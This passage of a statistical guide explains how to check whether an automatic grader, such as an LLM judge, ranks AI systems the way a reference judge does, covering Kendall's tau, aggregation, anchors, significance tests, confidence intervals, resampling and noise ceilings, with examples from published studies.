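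The argument also concerns systems that resemble the grader. Clarke and Dietz designed a system to score well with an automatic judge and entered it in the evaluation. It pooled the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them for relevance, and then had a model compare the best ones in pairs. The system ranked fifth under UMBRELA and 28th under human assessors. It didn't use UMBRELA's labels, so a rough imitation of the grader was enough to produce this gap.

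The simulation used UMBRELA's relevance labels to re-sort the passages that each submitted system had returned, then scored the new results with both the same UMBRELA labels and the human ones. Re-sorting also improved the systems' scores with the human labels, so developers would have an honest reason to do it. But it made UMBRELA much less useful as a grader. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA's labels, but between 0.68 and 0.72 with the human ones. Tau for the top 60 systems fell from about 0.85 to 0.63.

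Some of that fall may instead come from the systems becoming more alike, which probably happens if they all re-sort their results with the same labels. A narrower range lowers tau by itself. The −0.40 for the top five also comes from only ten pairs, seven of which UMBRELA reversed. A random order of five systems would do at least as badly about one time in four.

The same circularity can arise outside search. A developer may use a reward model to train some of the systems, or to pick the best of several outputs, and then test the same reward model as a candidate grader. Those systems' outputs have already been optimized or selected to score well on it, so it may give them all high scores and separate them poorly. Computing tau with and without these systems shows how much they affect the result.

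### Counting only close pairs

Easy comparisons can be removed by looking only at the top of the ranking, or by using what Gao and colleagues call controllable Kendall's tau. This measure keeps all the systems but counts a pair only if its two human ratings differ by no more than a threshold *u* and their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. The threshold excludes pairs that almost any grader would order correctly, and the confidence intervals exclude pairs whose order is unclear from the human ratings. The tau-b formula is then applied to the remaining pairs.

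The method works equally well with a reference judge. In the running example, if the reference judge can reliably separate systems at least two points apart and *u* is ten points, seven of the 15 pairs remain: A–B, A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D, C–E and D–E.

| Candidate grader | Tau-b on all 15 pairs | Tau-b on the seven close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Small judge | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Embedding score | 0.60 | 0.43 |
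| ROUGE-L | −0.14 | −0.62 |

The small judge improves because its only error was on C and D, which are one point apart. The embedding score gets worse because it had correctly ordered seven of the eight pairs it loses.

As Gao and colleagues lowered *u* from a value that kept all the pairs to one that kept 5% of them, agreement with the human ranking fell sharply for almost every judge. With GPT-4o as the judge and AlpacaEval's prompts, tau dropped by 0.25 when the pairs differed by about 40 points on Chatbot Arena's rating scale. A gap of that size means people prefer the better system about 56% of the time. Many practical comparisons are this close, such as the choice between two versions of a model from the same training run.

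Eighteen systems give only 153 pairs, and 5% of those is about eight, so the values at the smallest thresholds are very uncertain. A developer with six or ten systems will have even fewer close pairs. In the example above, one more error on the seven close pairs would lower the embedding score's tau from 0.43 to 0.14. For small sets, it may be more useful to list the close pairs and mark those the candidate grader reverses.

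### Scores, pairwise choices and aggregation

A developer also has to choose how to aggregate the scores or pairwise verdicts. For pairwise verdicts, the win rate and the Bradley–Terry model often give the same ranking. Fitting the model means finding the system strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable, and at those strengths each system's expected number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair of systems has been compared equally often, the model therefore ranks the systems in the same order as their win rates. The two rankings can differ when systems have been compared with different opponents. Suppose X wins half its comparisons against an opponent of strength 1, and Y wins 70% against an opponent of strength 0. Y has the higher win rate, but the model gives X a strength of 1 and Y a strength of 0.85.

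Gao and colleagues show how much these choices matter. The table compares the human ranking with the rankings by two of their judges, Meta's open-weight Llama-3.1-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo, and gives the tau for each judge on both sets of prompts.

| Verdicts and aggregation | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena Hard | GPT-4-turbo, AlpacaEval | GPT-4-turbo, Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, mean | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
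| Scores, median | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Scores converted to wins, Bradley–Terry | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Choice between two responses, Bradley–Terry | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Five-point comparison, Bradley–Terry | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Choice against one fixed opponent, Bradley–Terry | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

On AlpacaEval's prompts, Llama's mean scores reversed 46 of the 153 pairs, while its pairwise choices with Bradley–Terry reversed 18. A developer who had tried only mean scores would have rejected a judge that could do nearly as well as GPT-4-turbo. Most of the improvement came from the aggregation. Converting Llama's existing scores to wins, by recording only which of two systems scored higher on each item, cut the reversals from 46 to 21.

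Gao and colleagues explain that Llama gave most responses nearly the same score, so the systems' averages hardly differed. A few unusual scores can decide the order when averages are that close. If X beats Y by one point on nine items and loses the tenth by 20 points, X wins nine comparisons out of ten but has the lower average. Counting wins is better if the 20-point loss is a grading mistake, but the average may be better if X failed seriously on that item.

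Converting scores to wins does not always help. On Arena Hard's prompts, GPT-4-turbo did better with the mean, and the conversion lowered tau from 0.52 to 0.20 for Mixtral-8x7B, a smaller open-weight model. Counting wins may also match the human reference better because Chatbot Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to its votes. If a reference judge's ranking comes from mean scores, this advantage could shrink or disappear. A sensible starting point is to aggregate both graders' verdicts in the same way and to report any other aggregation of the candidate's verdicts separately.

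When Gao and colleagues gave pairwise comparison no more judge calls than scoring, it kept some of its advantage for several open-weight judges. Within that limit, using more items with few comparisons each worked better than using fewer items with many comparisons each.

### The prompt format

Gera and colleagues tested ten language models as judges, each with four prompt formats: numeric scores, verbal labels, the probability of answering "yes", and a comparison with a response from GPT-4-0314. They found the prompt format "nearly as important" for the ranking as the choice of judge model. Numeric scores and verbal labels gave significantly better rankings than the other two formats, although GPT-4o did best with the comparison.

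The formats produce different distributions of scores. Judges that could use any number from 0 to 100 repeatedly used the same few, and the labels produced even more ties. The "yes" probabilities were mostly very close to 0 or 1, which left tiny gaps between responses and made the ranking sensitive to the aggregation method. Direct scores, and labels especially, also made judges more decisive. Where people preferred one system about 80% of the time, Llama-3.1-405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. Wider margins can help establish the order of two systems with fewer items.

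These results seem to contradict the advantage that Gao and colleagues found for pairwise choices, but the two studies tested different kinds of comparison. JuStRank's judges compared each response with one fixed opponent and also said whether the preference was slight or strong. Gao and colleagues found the advantage when judges simply chose between two responses, and adding degrees of preference usually made the rankings worse.

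Tau also depends on other details of the setup. Llama-3.1-70B scored single responses to Arena Hard prompts in both Gao and colleagues' study and JuStRank. With scores converted to wins, its tau with the human ranking was 0.56 in Gao and colleagues' study and 0.80 in JuStRank. The studies used different scoring prompts, different systems (18 in Gao and colleagues' study and 63 in JuStRank) and human rankings from different parts of Chatbot Arena. The published results are not enough to determine which of these differences was responsible.

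JuStRank's 0.80 is also the best of 16 results for that model, from four formats and four aggregation methods. The highest of many results overstates how well the grader will do next time, because it is partly luck. A developer can try several formats and aggregations on one set of items, fix the best combination, and then compute tau on items not used to choose it. Testing it on new systems as well guards against a format that happens to suit the original ones.

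### Choosing a fixed opponent

When every system is compared with one fixed opponent, or anchor, the ranking can depend on the choice of anchor. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*. They had five judges compare every pair of 22 models on their responses to 750 prompts from a later version of Arena Hard, which took 173,250 verdicts per judge. They then used each model in turn as the anchor, keeping only the verdicts that involved it, and checked the resulting ranking against the same judge's ranking from all pairs.

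With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Google's Gemma 3 27B, with a tau of 0.96, and the worst was OpenAI's o3, with 0.82. Gemma's ranking reversed five of the 231 pairs and o3's reversed 21, with the same judge and responses. Across the five judges, the gap in tau between the best and worst anchor ranged from 0.13 to 0.19.

The strongest and weakest models made the worst anchors. A very strong anchor wins so often that comparisons with it barely distinguish the other systems. DeepSeek-V3 preferred o3 to every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave no information about how the others compared. In the running example, F would be a poor anchor because A to E would all beat it most of the time. C or D would be better.

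Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two systems if the systems get different verdicts against the anchor. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the anchor and 61% with o3 Mini, the best anchor on this measure. A developer needs 617 informative prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting that one system wins 55% of them against another, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. That requires about 1,000 prompts in total with o3 Mini and 1,370 with o3, but the benchmark has only 750.

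The researchers also compared the effect of the anchor with the effect of the judge, using the human ranking from Chatbot Arena as the reference. The best and worst anchors were 0.18 to 0.31 apart, depending on the judge, while the best and worst of the five judges were 0.18 apart when they compared all pairs. This comparison exaggerates the anchor's importance, because the extremes of 22 anchors will usually be further apart than those of five judges. The standard deviations are a fairer comparison, and they are similar, at about 0.06 across anchors for DeepSeek-V3 and about 0.07 across judges.

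For three systems, an anchor from outside the set doesn't reduce the number of verdicts, since there are only three pairs to compare. When testing whether several new methods improve on an existing one, the existing method is the natural anchor, but the results then give little information about the order of the new methods. For a full ranking of a larger set, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a model from the middle of that set, so a group of strong systems needs a strong anchor. In their data, ten prompts were enough to identify the least informative anchors. A developer can therefore try several anchors on a few prompts, choose one, and use it for both the reference judge and the candidate grader.

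## Testing significance when there are only a few systems

Even a well-designed comparison may include only five or six systems. A significance test measures the probability that a grader whose ranking is unrelated to the reference judge's would reach the observed tau by chance. With so few systems, this probability can be calculated exactly by listing every possible ranking.

### Counting the possible orders

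If the candidate grader's ranking is unrelated to the reference judge's, all *n*! possible orders of the *n* systems are equally likely. The exact test counts the orders with no more discordant pairs than the candidate grader's ranking. It doubles that count, to include the orders equally close to the exact reverse, and divides by *n*!. The result is the p-value, the chance that an unrelated grader would have a tau at least this far from zero. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 is significant.

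Four systems have 24 possible orders, and only one matches the reference judge's. A two-sided test also counts the exact reverse of that order, so perfect agreement has a p-value of 2/24, or 0.083, and no result on four systems can be significant at the 0.05 level. With five systems, perfect agreement has a p-value of 2/120, or 0.017.

Adding one system at a time makes it easier to count the orders with a given number of discordant pairs. The system that the reference judge ranks last can be inserted anywhere in an order of the other *n* − 1 systems. It creates no discordant pairs at the bottom, one if it is placed one position higher, and so on up to *n* − 1 at the top. The number of orders of *n* systems with *k* discordant pairs is therefore the sum of the numbers of orders of *n* − 1 systems with *k*, *k* − 1, and so on down to *k* − (*n* − 1) discordant pairs.

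For four systems, the numbers of orders with zero to six discordant pairs are 1, 3, 5, 6, 5, 3 and 1. For five systems they begin 1, 4, 9, 15, and for six systems 1, 5, 14, 29. Six of the 720 orders of six systems therefore have at most one discordant pair, which gives a two-sided p-value of 12/720, or 0.017. Twenty have at most two, which gives 40/720, or 0.056. Exact probabilities are also practical for much larger sets, since the *Kendall's Tau Distribution* function in the StatsDirect statistics package gives them for up to 50 systems.

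The table lists the p-values for up to three reversed pairs, and the most reversals that still leave tau significant at the 5% level.

| Systems | Pairs | p, none reversed | p, one reversed | p, two reversed | p, three reversed | Most reversals still significant | Tau at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.750 | 1.000 | – | – |
| 5 | 10 | 0.017 | 0.083 | 0.233 | 0.483 | 0 | 1.00 |
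| 6 | 15 | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.136 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 21 | <0.001 | 0.003 | 0.011 | 0.030 | 3 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 28 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 5 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 36 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 8 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 45 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 11 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 190 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 64 | 0.33 |

In the running example, the small judge reverses one of 15 pairs and has a p-value of 0.017. The embedding score reverses three and has a p-value of 0.136. Without system F, the small judge's tau falls only slightly, from 0.87 to 0.80, but its p-value rises to 0.083. The result is no longer significant almost entirely because there are five systems instead of six.

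A developer who decides in advance to test only for agreement, and not for a reversed order, does not need to double the p-value. This one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.042 for perfect agreement on four systems, and the same for five systems with one pair reversed. Switching to it after seeing a two-sided p-value of 0.083 would double the risk of a false positive.

### Ties and software defaults

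The exact counts assume that neither grader ties any systems. If there are no ties, SciPy's function for Kendall's tau uses them for sets of moderate size and returns a two-sided p-value. If there is even one tie, SciPy switches to a normal approximation. This treats the tau of an unrelated grader as normally distributed around zero with a variance of

2(2*n* + 5) / (9*n*(*n* − 1))

and then corrects the variance for ties. Requesting the exact method on tied data raises an error.

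The approximation is meant for large samples. For four systems in perfect agreement, it gives a p-value of 0.042, half the exact value. This makes the result appear significant at the 0.05 level, which is impossible with only four systems. For six systems with two reversed pairs, it gives 0.039, while the exact value is 0.056.

A permutation test solves the problem by keeping one grader's scores fixed, assigning the other grader's scores to the systems in every possible way, and computing tau-b each time. The p-value is the share of these taus at least as far from zero as the observed one. In SciPy's example, which has seven observations and a tie in each variable, tau-b is 0.55. The default p-value is 0.091, and the permutation test gives 0.122. For ROUGE-L, which ties B and C, the default p-value is 0.70, and the permutation test gives 0.86.

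Six systems have only 720 possible assignments, but ten have 3.6 million, so a random sample of about 10,000 is more practical for larger sets. The sample should include the observed assignment so that the p-value cannot be zero.

Ties can also make a result look more significant than it was. Rounding the small judge's scores to the nearest five raised its tau-b to 0.966. It also lowers the p-value from 0.017 to 0.006, because only four of the 720 assignments then give a tau-b as far from zero.

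### What a p-value leaves open

The test only checks whether the two rankings are related at all, which is a very low bar for a grader meant to replace the reference judge. With ten systems, a grader can reverse 11 of the 45 pairs, almost a quarter, and its tau will still be significant. With 20 systems, it can reverse a third of the pairs. Claude Opus 5.5's tau of 0.67 in Han and Kim's comparison of nine systems has an exact p-value of 0.013, but few developers would treat its ranking and the voters' ranking as interchangeable.

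A large p-value is not good evidence that the graders disagree, either. When two graders put four systems in exactly the same order, the p-value is 0.083, and the embedding score has a p-value of 0.136 even though it orders 80% of the pairs correctly. SciPy's tutorial *Kendall's tau test* warns that a small p-value does not show a large effect and that the test provides no evidence for the absence of a relation.

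With only six systems, a fairly good grader would usually fail the significance test. In the Mallows model, a simple model of imperfect rankings, each additional discordant pair multiplies the probability of an order by a fixed factor. With six systems and a factor of 0.454, the grader's tau averages 0.60 but would be significant in only 24% of tests. With ten systems and the same average tau, it would be significant in 76% of tests.

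### Testing against a minimum tau

A more useful test is whether tau exceeds a minimum that the developer set in advance. The Mallows model can provide this test if we assume that the grader's tau averages exactly that minimum, instead of assuming that the rankings are unrelated. The p-value is then the probability that such a grader would reverse no more pairs than the candidate did.

Suppose the minimum tau is 0.60. On six systems, a grader with that average tau would still match the reference judge's exact order 7% of the time, so even a perfect result can't show at the 5% level that tau is above 0.60. On ten systems, showing this requires an observed tau of at least 0.91, which means the candidate grader can reverse at most two of the 45 pairs. These figures are only a guide, because the model spreads errors in a particular way, while real graders make more errors on close pairs. They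 still show that establishing good agreement takes much more evidence than ruling out no agreement.

### Testing the reversed pairs

With so few systems, a developer can often learn more from the reversed pairs than from any test of tau. For each reversed pair, the developer can check whether one system's lead under the reference judge could be due to chance in which items were in the test. The precision of this check depends on the number of items, which is often in the hundreds, so it can be useful even with only six systems.

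If the reference judge scores every system on the same 500 items, and the difference between two systems' scores on an item has a standard deviation of 22 points, the average difference has a standard error of 22/√500, or about one point. The small judge reverses only C and D, which are one point apart. That gap is about one standard error, so the reference judge's scores don't establish their order. The embedding score also reverses A and B, which are three points apart, and A and D, which are nine points apart. Those gaps are about three and nine standard errors, too large to explain by the choice of items.

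The same calculation applies to the embedding score's leads in the other direction. If both graders' leads are well outside the noise and point opposite ways, the graders really disagree about that pair. If either lead is within the noise, more items might remove the disagreement. This calculation covers only the noise from the choice of items. A judge adds more noise if its verdicts change when it grades the same outputs again.

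### Confidence intervals for tau

A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for tau, which a p-value does not. The usual method starts with the Fisher transformation, artanh τ = ½ ln((1 + τ)/(1 − τ)), which stretches the scale near −1 and 1 so that the error is closer to normal. In 1957, the statisticians Fieller, Hartley and Pearson proposed 0.437/(*n* − 4) as the variance on the transformed scale. The limits of a 95% interval are then

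tanh(artanh τ ± 1.96 √(0.437/(*n* − 4)))

The method cannot be used with four systems, where the denominator is zero, or with perfect agreement, where the transformed tau is infinite. It is also unreliable close to those cases. *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations* (Bonett and Wright, 2000) describes the variance as accurate only for taus below 0.8 in absolute value, and cites simulations in which the interval worked reasonably well with more than ten observations. The formula assumes that the two sets of scores would follow a joint normal distribution after some order-preserving change of scale. *The Significance of Rank Correlations Where Parental Correlation Exists* (Daniels and Kendall, 1947) notes that tau approaches a normal distribution fairly quickly as the sample grows, unless its true value is close to 1, as a good candidate grader's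 should be.

Another approach estimates the variance from the data by comparing each system's balance of concordant and discordant pairs with the overall tau. The more these balances vary across systems, the larger the estimated variance. Long and Cliff (1997), in *Confidence intervals for Kendall's tau*, tested several intervals in simulations with 10, 50 and 200 observations and true taus up to 0.71, and an interval using this kind of estimate performed best. Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2025), in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations*, call the Fieller variance inaccurate and extend the data-based estimate to tied scores. They found that combining this estimate with the Fisher transformation fixed intervals that were too narrow at high correlations, but their smallest samples had 50 observations.

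The two approaches give very different intervals for the small judge:

| Candidate grader | Tau | 95% interval, Fieller variance | 95% interval, variance from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small judge | 0.87 | 0.38 to 0.98 | −0.05 to 0.99 |
| Embedding score | 0.60 | −0.22 to 0.92 | −0.03 to 0.89 |

The data-based interval for the small judge includes zero, although the exact test rejects a tau of zero with a p-value of 0.017. With six systems, neither interval is very reliable, and the exact test is a better way to judge whether any relation exists. The intervals do show that results from six systems are compatible with anything from a poor grader to an excellent one.

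A narrow confidence interval for tau requires far more systems than most comparisons have. By Bonett and Wright's calculations, a 95% interval 0.2 wide needs 27 systems if tau is about 0.8, and 73 if it is about 0.6. Grading more items doesn't reduce these numbers, because the formula treats the systems as a random sample from a larger population and counts each system as one observation.

### Resampling systems or items

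The systems are often not a random sample from a larger population. A developer may care only about the six systems at hand, in which case the uncertainty comes from the test items. The bootstrap, which recomputes a result on many random resamples of the data, can handle either case, depending on whether it resamples systems or items.

Resampling items means drawing 500 at random from the 500 in the test, allowing repeats, and using the same draw for every system and both graders. Recomputing the averages and tau for each of a few thousand such draws gives a set of taus, and the range to report is the one that holds the middle 95% of them. Resampling systems means drawing six from the six, again allowing repeats, and keeping all the items. The two methods can also be combined.

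Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods*, tested how well each version predicts results on new data. They used three collections of human-rated summaries, with 58, 16 and 25 systems. They randomly split the systems and the input documents in half 1,000 times. Each time, they computed a 95% interval for one metric's correlation with the human ratings on one half and checked whether the interval contained the correlation on the other half. The table gives the results for Pearson's correlation between system averages.

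| What the bootstrap resamples | What the interval generalizes to | Contained the new result, 58 systems | 16 systems | 25 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | New items, same systems | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Systems | New systems, same items | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Both | New items and new systems | 82% | 98% | 94% |

Resampling items did worst, which suggests that the choice of systems contributed more uncertainty than the choice of items. Deutsch and colleagues wanted 95% of intervals to contain the other half's result, and recommended resampling both systems and items. That target is a little too high for an interval meant to contain the true correlation, because the other half's result is also noisy. If the two halves are equally noisy, a correct 95% interval for the true correlation contains the other half's result only about 83% of the time. Resampling both therefore gives intervals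 that are somewhat wide for the true correlation but well suited to predicting the result of the next test.

These intervals can be very wide. For ROUGE-2, the interval for Kendall's tau ran from 0.49 to 0.74 with 58 systems, and from −0.09 to 0.84 with 16. On the smaller set, ROUGE-2 might order anywhere from 9% to 54% of the pairs of systems differently than people do.

Resampling systems fails when there are only six. A resample contains about four different systems on average, and the rest are copies that tie with their originals. If the candidate grader matches the reference order exactly, every resample for which tau-b is defined gives a value of 1, so the interval runs from 1 to 1 and suggests certainty where there is almost none. Resampling items avoids this problem, but the resampled taus tend to fall below the observed one when agreement is high. This is because the observed averages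 already contain noise from the choice of items, and resampling adds more, which changes the order of systems with close scores.

Which version to use depends on how the developer will use the grader. Resampling items is enough for ranking a fixed set of systems once. If the grader will rank future systems, the developer needs evidence from more systems, and no resampling scheme can provide that from six.

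### Comparing two candidate graders

The small judge has a tau of 0.87 and the embedding score has a tau of 0.60, but a separate test is needed to tell whether the small judge is really better. Checking whether their confidence intervals overlap isn't enough, because both taus come from the same systems and the same reference ranking. They therefore share part of their error, and the difference between them can be estimated more precisely than either tau.

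Mrkvička and Radimský (2026), in *Exact Comparison of Explanatory Strength of Two Dependent Predictors*, propose a test that tosses a coin for each system to decide whether to swap the two graders' ranks for it. The test recomputes both taus and their difference, then repeats the process with new tosses. If the graders are equally good and otherwise interchangeable, the observed difference should be typical of the differences that swapping produces.

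In the running example, the small judge and the embedding score both rank C fourth, E fifth and F sixth. Only swaps of A, B and D can change the difference between the graders, so there are eight distinct outcomes. Four of them give a difference at least as large as the observed 0.267 in either direction, so the p-value is 0.50. It could not have been lower than 2/8, or 0.25, however large the difference, so this test cannot show a significant difference between two graders that rank six systems this similarly.

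The swap has to keep each system's two ranks together. Shuffling each grader's scores separately ignores the graders' tendency to agree, and in Mrkvička and Radimský's simulations the resulting test became unreliable as that agreement grew. Their swap test kept its false-positive rate near 5% for Kendall's tau with samples of 10 to 100. The paired bootstrap, which resamples observations, was too conservative in small samples and missed real differences. They call their test exact, but it is exact only if the graders are fully interchangeable when neither is better, and two graders with the same true tau can still make different kinds of errors.

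Deutsch and colleagues swap scores at a finer level. Their preferred test puts both graders' scores on a common scale, then swaps or keeps the two scores for each output separately. With six systems and 500 items, that allows 3,000 possible swaps instead of six. To measure how often the test finds a real difference, they created a worse version of ROUGE-1 that used only a random share of each summary's words. On the collection with 16 systems, the swap test detected the difference more often than a paired bootstrap or Williams' test, a formula for comparing two correlations that share a variable, which was then standard in machine translation. Those two tests almost never detected the difference from system averages.

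Williams' test is more useful when correlations are high. In a 2019 translation contest where the correlations averaged about 0.9, it found significant differences in 81 of 231 pairs of metrics. When Deutsch and colleagues shifted the correlations down to an average of 0.6, it found significant differences in only three pairs.

Their simulation measured missed differences but not false positives, which swapping single outputs may produce. With hundreds of items per system, random swaps leave both graders with nearly the same averages, so the recomputed differences in tau cluster near zero. A moderate difference can then look significant even if it arose only because these systems happened to suit one grader. A small p-value from this test is good evidence that the graders differ on the systems tested, but it doesn't show that the same grader would do better on other systems. The paper expresses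 more confidence about other systems than the method seems to justify.

### Testing many graders at once

Trying more graders raises the chance that a useless one passes. If ten graders produce rankings unrelated to the judge's, and each has an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is about 40%. The exact test is somewhat safer on small sets because only certain p-values are possible. With six systems, the largest possible p-value below 0.05 is 0.017, so the chance with ten graders is about 15%.

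The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For the three candidate graders in the running example, the threshold becomes 0.05/3, or 0.0167. The small judge's p-value is 12/720, which exactly equals the threshold, so it just passes. If the developer had tried a fourth grader, the threshold would have been 0.0125 and the small judge would have failed. On five systems, where perfect agreement has a p-value of 0.0167, no grader can pass if the developer tests more than three.

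The number of tests grows faster when candidate graders are also compared with one another. Four candidates form six pairs, and ten form 45. A developer who already uses a cheap grader can run fewer tests by comparing each new candidate only with that grader.

The correction does not protect against a more common problem, which is choosing the grader with the highest tau and trusting that value. Suppose five graders are equally good, each with an average tau of 0.60 on six systems under the Mallows model. Each has a 24% chance of reversing at most one pair, which gives a tau of at least 0.87. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one grader does this is 74%. That grader would correctly pass the exact test, since its ranking really is related to the reference judge's. But its tau would probably be lower on the next set of systems, so the developer needs to estimate it on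 fresh data, as when choosing among prompt formats.

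## Measuring how far the reference judge disagrees with itself

If the reference judge graded the same outputs again, some of its verdicts would change, and two systems with close scores might trade places. A developer can't expect a candidate grader to match the reference ranking more closely than the judge's own repeat ranking does. The tau between the judge's repeated rankings is called the noise ceiling. A candidate with a tau of 0.80 has a lot of room to improve if the ceiling is 0.98, but very little if it is 0.82.

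### The noise ceiling

Neuroscientists use the same idea when they compare models with noisy brain recordings. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* defines the noise ceiling as the correlation that the true model would reach, given the noise in the data. Researchers should look for a better model if the best one falls short of the ceiling, but they need better data if it reaches a ceiling far below 1. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* notes that reaching the ceiling only means that the data cannot reject the model, not that the model is correct.

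The tau between two runs slightly understates the ceiling, because both runs are noisy while a candidate grader may not be. Suppose the reference judge puts C above D in 80% of runs. Two runs disagree about the pair 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), but a candidate that always puts C first disagrees with any one run only 20% of the time. For Pearson's correlation, *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) gives the equivalent rule that the correlation between two sets of ratings is roughly the square of a perfect predictor's correlation with one set. If two sets correlate at 0.81, a perfect predictor would correlate with one set at about 0.90.

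With several runs, a developer can estimate a range for the ceiling, as the toolbox does. The average tau between each run and the combined ranking from the other runs slightly underestimates the ceiling. The average tau between each run and the single ranking that best fits all the runs slightly overestimates it, because that ranking also fits the runs' noise.

A judge can have a high ceiling and still be wrong. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, nine of 12 judges needed only one grading to reach the study's standard of reliability, but their scores were wrong in a direction specific to each judge. Averaging more runs of such a judge makes its ranking steadier but not more accurate.

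### Changing verdicts and the choice of items

A ranking can also depend on which items happen to be in the test, and regrading the same items does not reveal this. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of noise:

total variance = variance from the choice of items + average variance between runs on the same item

Wang's runs regenerate the models' answers rather than a judge's verdicts, but the arithmetic is the same. In one of his examples, model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52. If neither model ever changes an answer, B will come out ahead every time the test is repeated on the same 100 questions. But the number correct still has a standard deviation of about five from one set of questions to another, so B's lead is weak evidence that it is the better model.

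In the running example, the difference between C's and D's scores on an item has a standard deviation of 22 points, or a variance of 484. Suppose regrading shows that the reference judge's changing verdicts contribute a variance of 100. The other 384 comes from the choice of items. Over 500 items, these correspond to standard errors of 0.45 and 0.88 points, which combine to 0.98. (The combined figure doesn't require a rerun, because scores from a single run already contain both kinds of noise. The rerun shows how much comes from each.)

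If C's true lead over D is one point, the judge would rank D above C in only about 1% of reruns on the same items, but in about 15% of tests with 500 new items. The noise ceiling estimated from reruns would therefore be almost 1. Two tests with separate sets of items would disagree about C and D roughly a quarter of the time, and when they did, tau would fall to 0.87, the same as the small judge's.

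The rerun figure is the right ceiling for reproducing this particular ranking, because the candidate grades the same items and their selection affects both rankings in much the same way. But reproducing the ranking is of little use to a developer if another 500 items might reverse it. The check should therefore include both reruns and resampled items.

### How to run the check

1. Keep the systems' outputs fixed and have the reference judge grade them several times with the same prompt and settings. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, recommends at least five runs.
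2. Compute tau between every two runs, and report the average and the lowest value.
3. Compute the candidate grader's tau with each run separately and compare the average with the ceiling. If the candidate is also a language model, rerun it too.
4. Resample the items with a paired bootstrap, which uses the same draw of items for every system and both graders. For each item drawn, pick one of the judge's runs at random before recomputing the systems' scores.
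5. Mark a pair as unresolved if the leading system stays ahead in fewer than 97.5% of the resamples, which corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level.

In the running example, C would stay ahead of D in about 85% of resamples, so the pair is unresolved. A would stay ahead of B, which is three points behind, in about 99.9% of resamples.

Calling two systems tied whenever their separate confidence intervals overlap produces too many ties, because it ignores the difficulty of the items they share. Testing whether each system clearly beats a fixed opponent produces too few, because systems that win 80% and 78% of their comparisons may both be far ahead of the opponent without being distinguishable from each other.

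Caching can make reruns useless. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) found that the service used to call the judges returned a stored copy of the earlier reply for 99.8% of repeated requests, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. The response identifiers revealed the problem. Developers should turn caching off, or at least check that each reply is new.

Setting the judge's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most probable next word, reduces run-to-run noise but may not remove it. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance between runs, depending on the judge. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three judges grade 15 law exam answers three times each at temperature zero. Self-agreement was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4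 Pro, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Each additional run on the full test costs as much as the first. For a fifth of that cost, the developer can regrade a random 100 of the 500 items, estimate the run-to-run variance per item, and scale that estimate to the full test.

### Ten reruns of four judges

Ayyagari tested four judges at temperature zero: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. Each judge graded the same outputs from ten systems ten times. On Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), the judges compared each response with one from a fixed GPT-4 model, and Ayyagari ranked the systems by win rate. Sonnet 4.6 did not finish AlpacaEval.

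The flip rate in the table is the chance that two runs give different verdicts on the same comparison. The last three columns count how many of the nine neighbouring pairs in each Arena-Hard ranking were unresolved when the bootstrap included only item noise, only run-to-run noise, or both.

| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval | Average tau between runs, Arena-Hard | Unresolved, items only | Unresolved, runs only | Unresolved, both |
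|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% | 0.96 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.98 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% | 0.90 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | – | 0.92 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

Most of the changes came from a minority of items. On Arena-Hard, Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of comparisons. On the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

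Most of these changes cancelled out in the averages. If ties are rare, a flip rate of 4.9% produces a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points in a win rate over 500 prompts. The choice of prompts produces a standard error of about 2.2 points when the win rate is near 50%, although part of that error cancels when comparing two systems on the same prompts.

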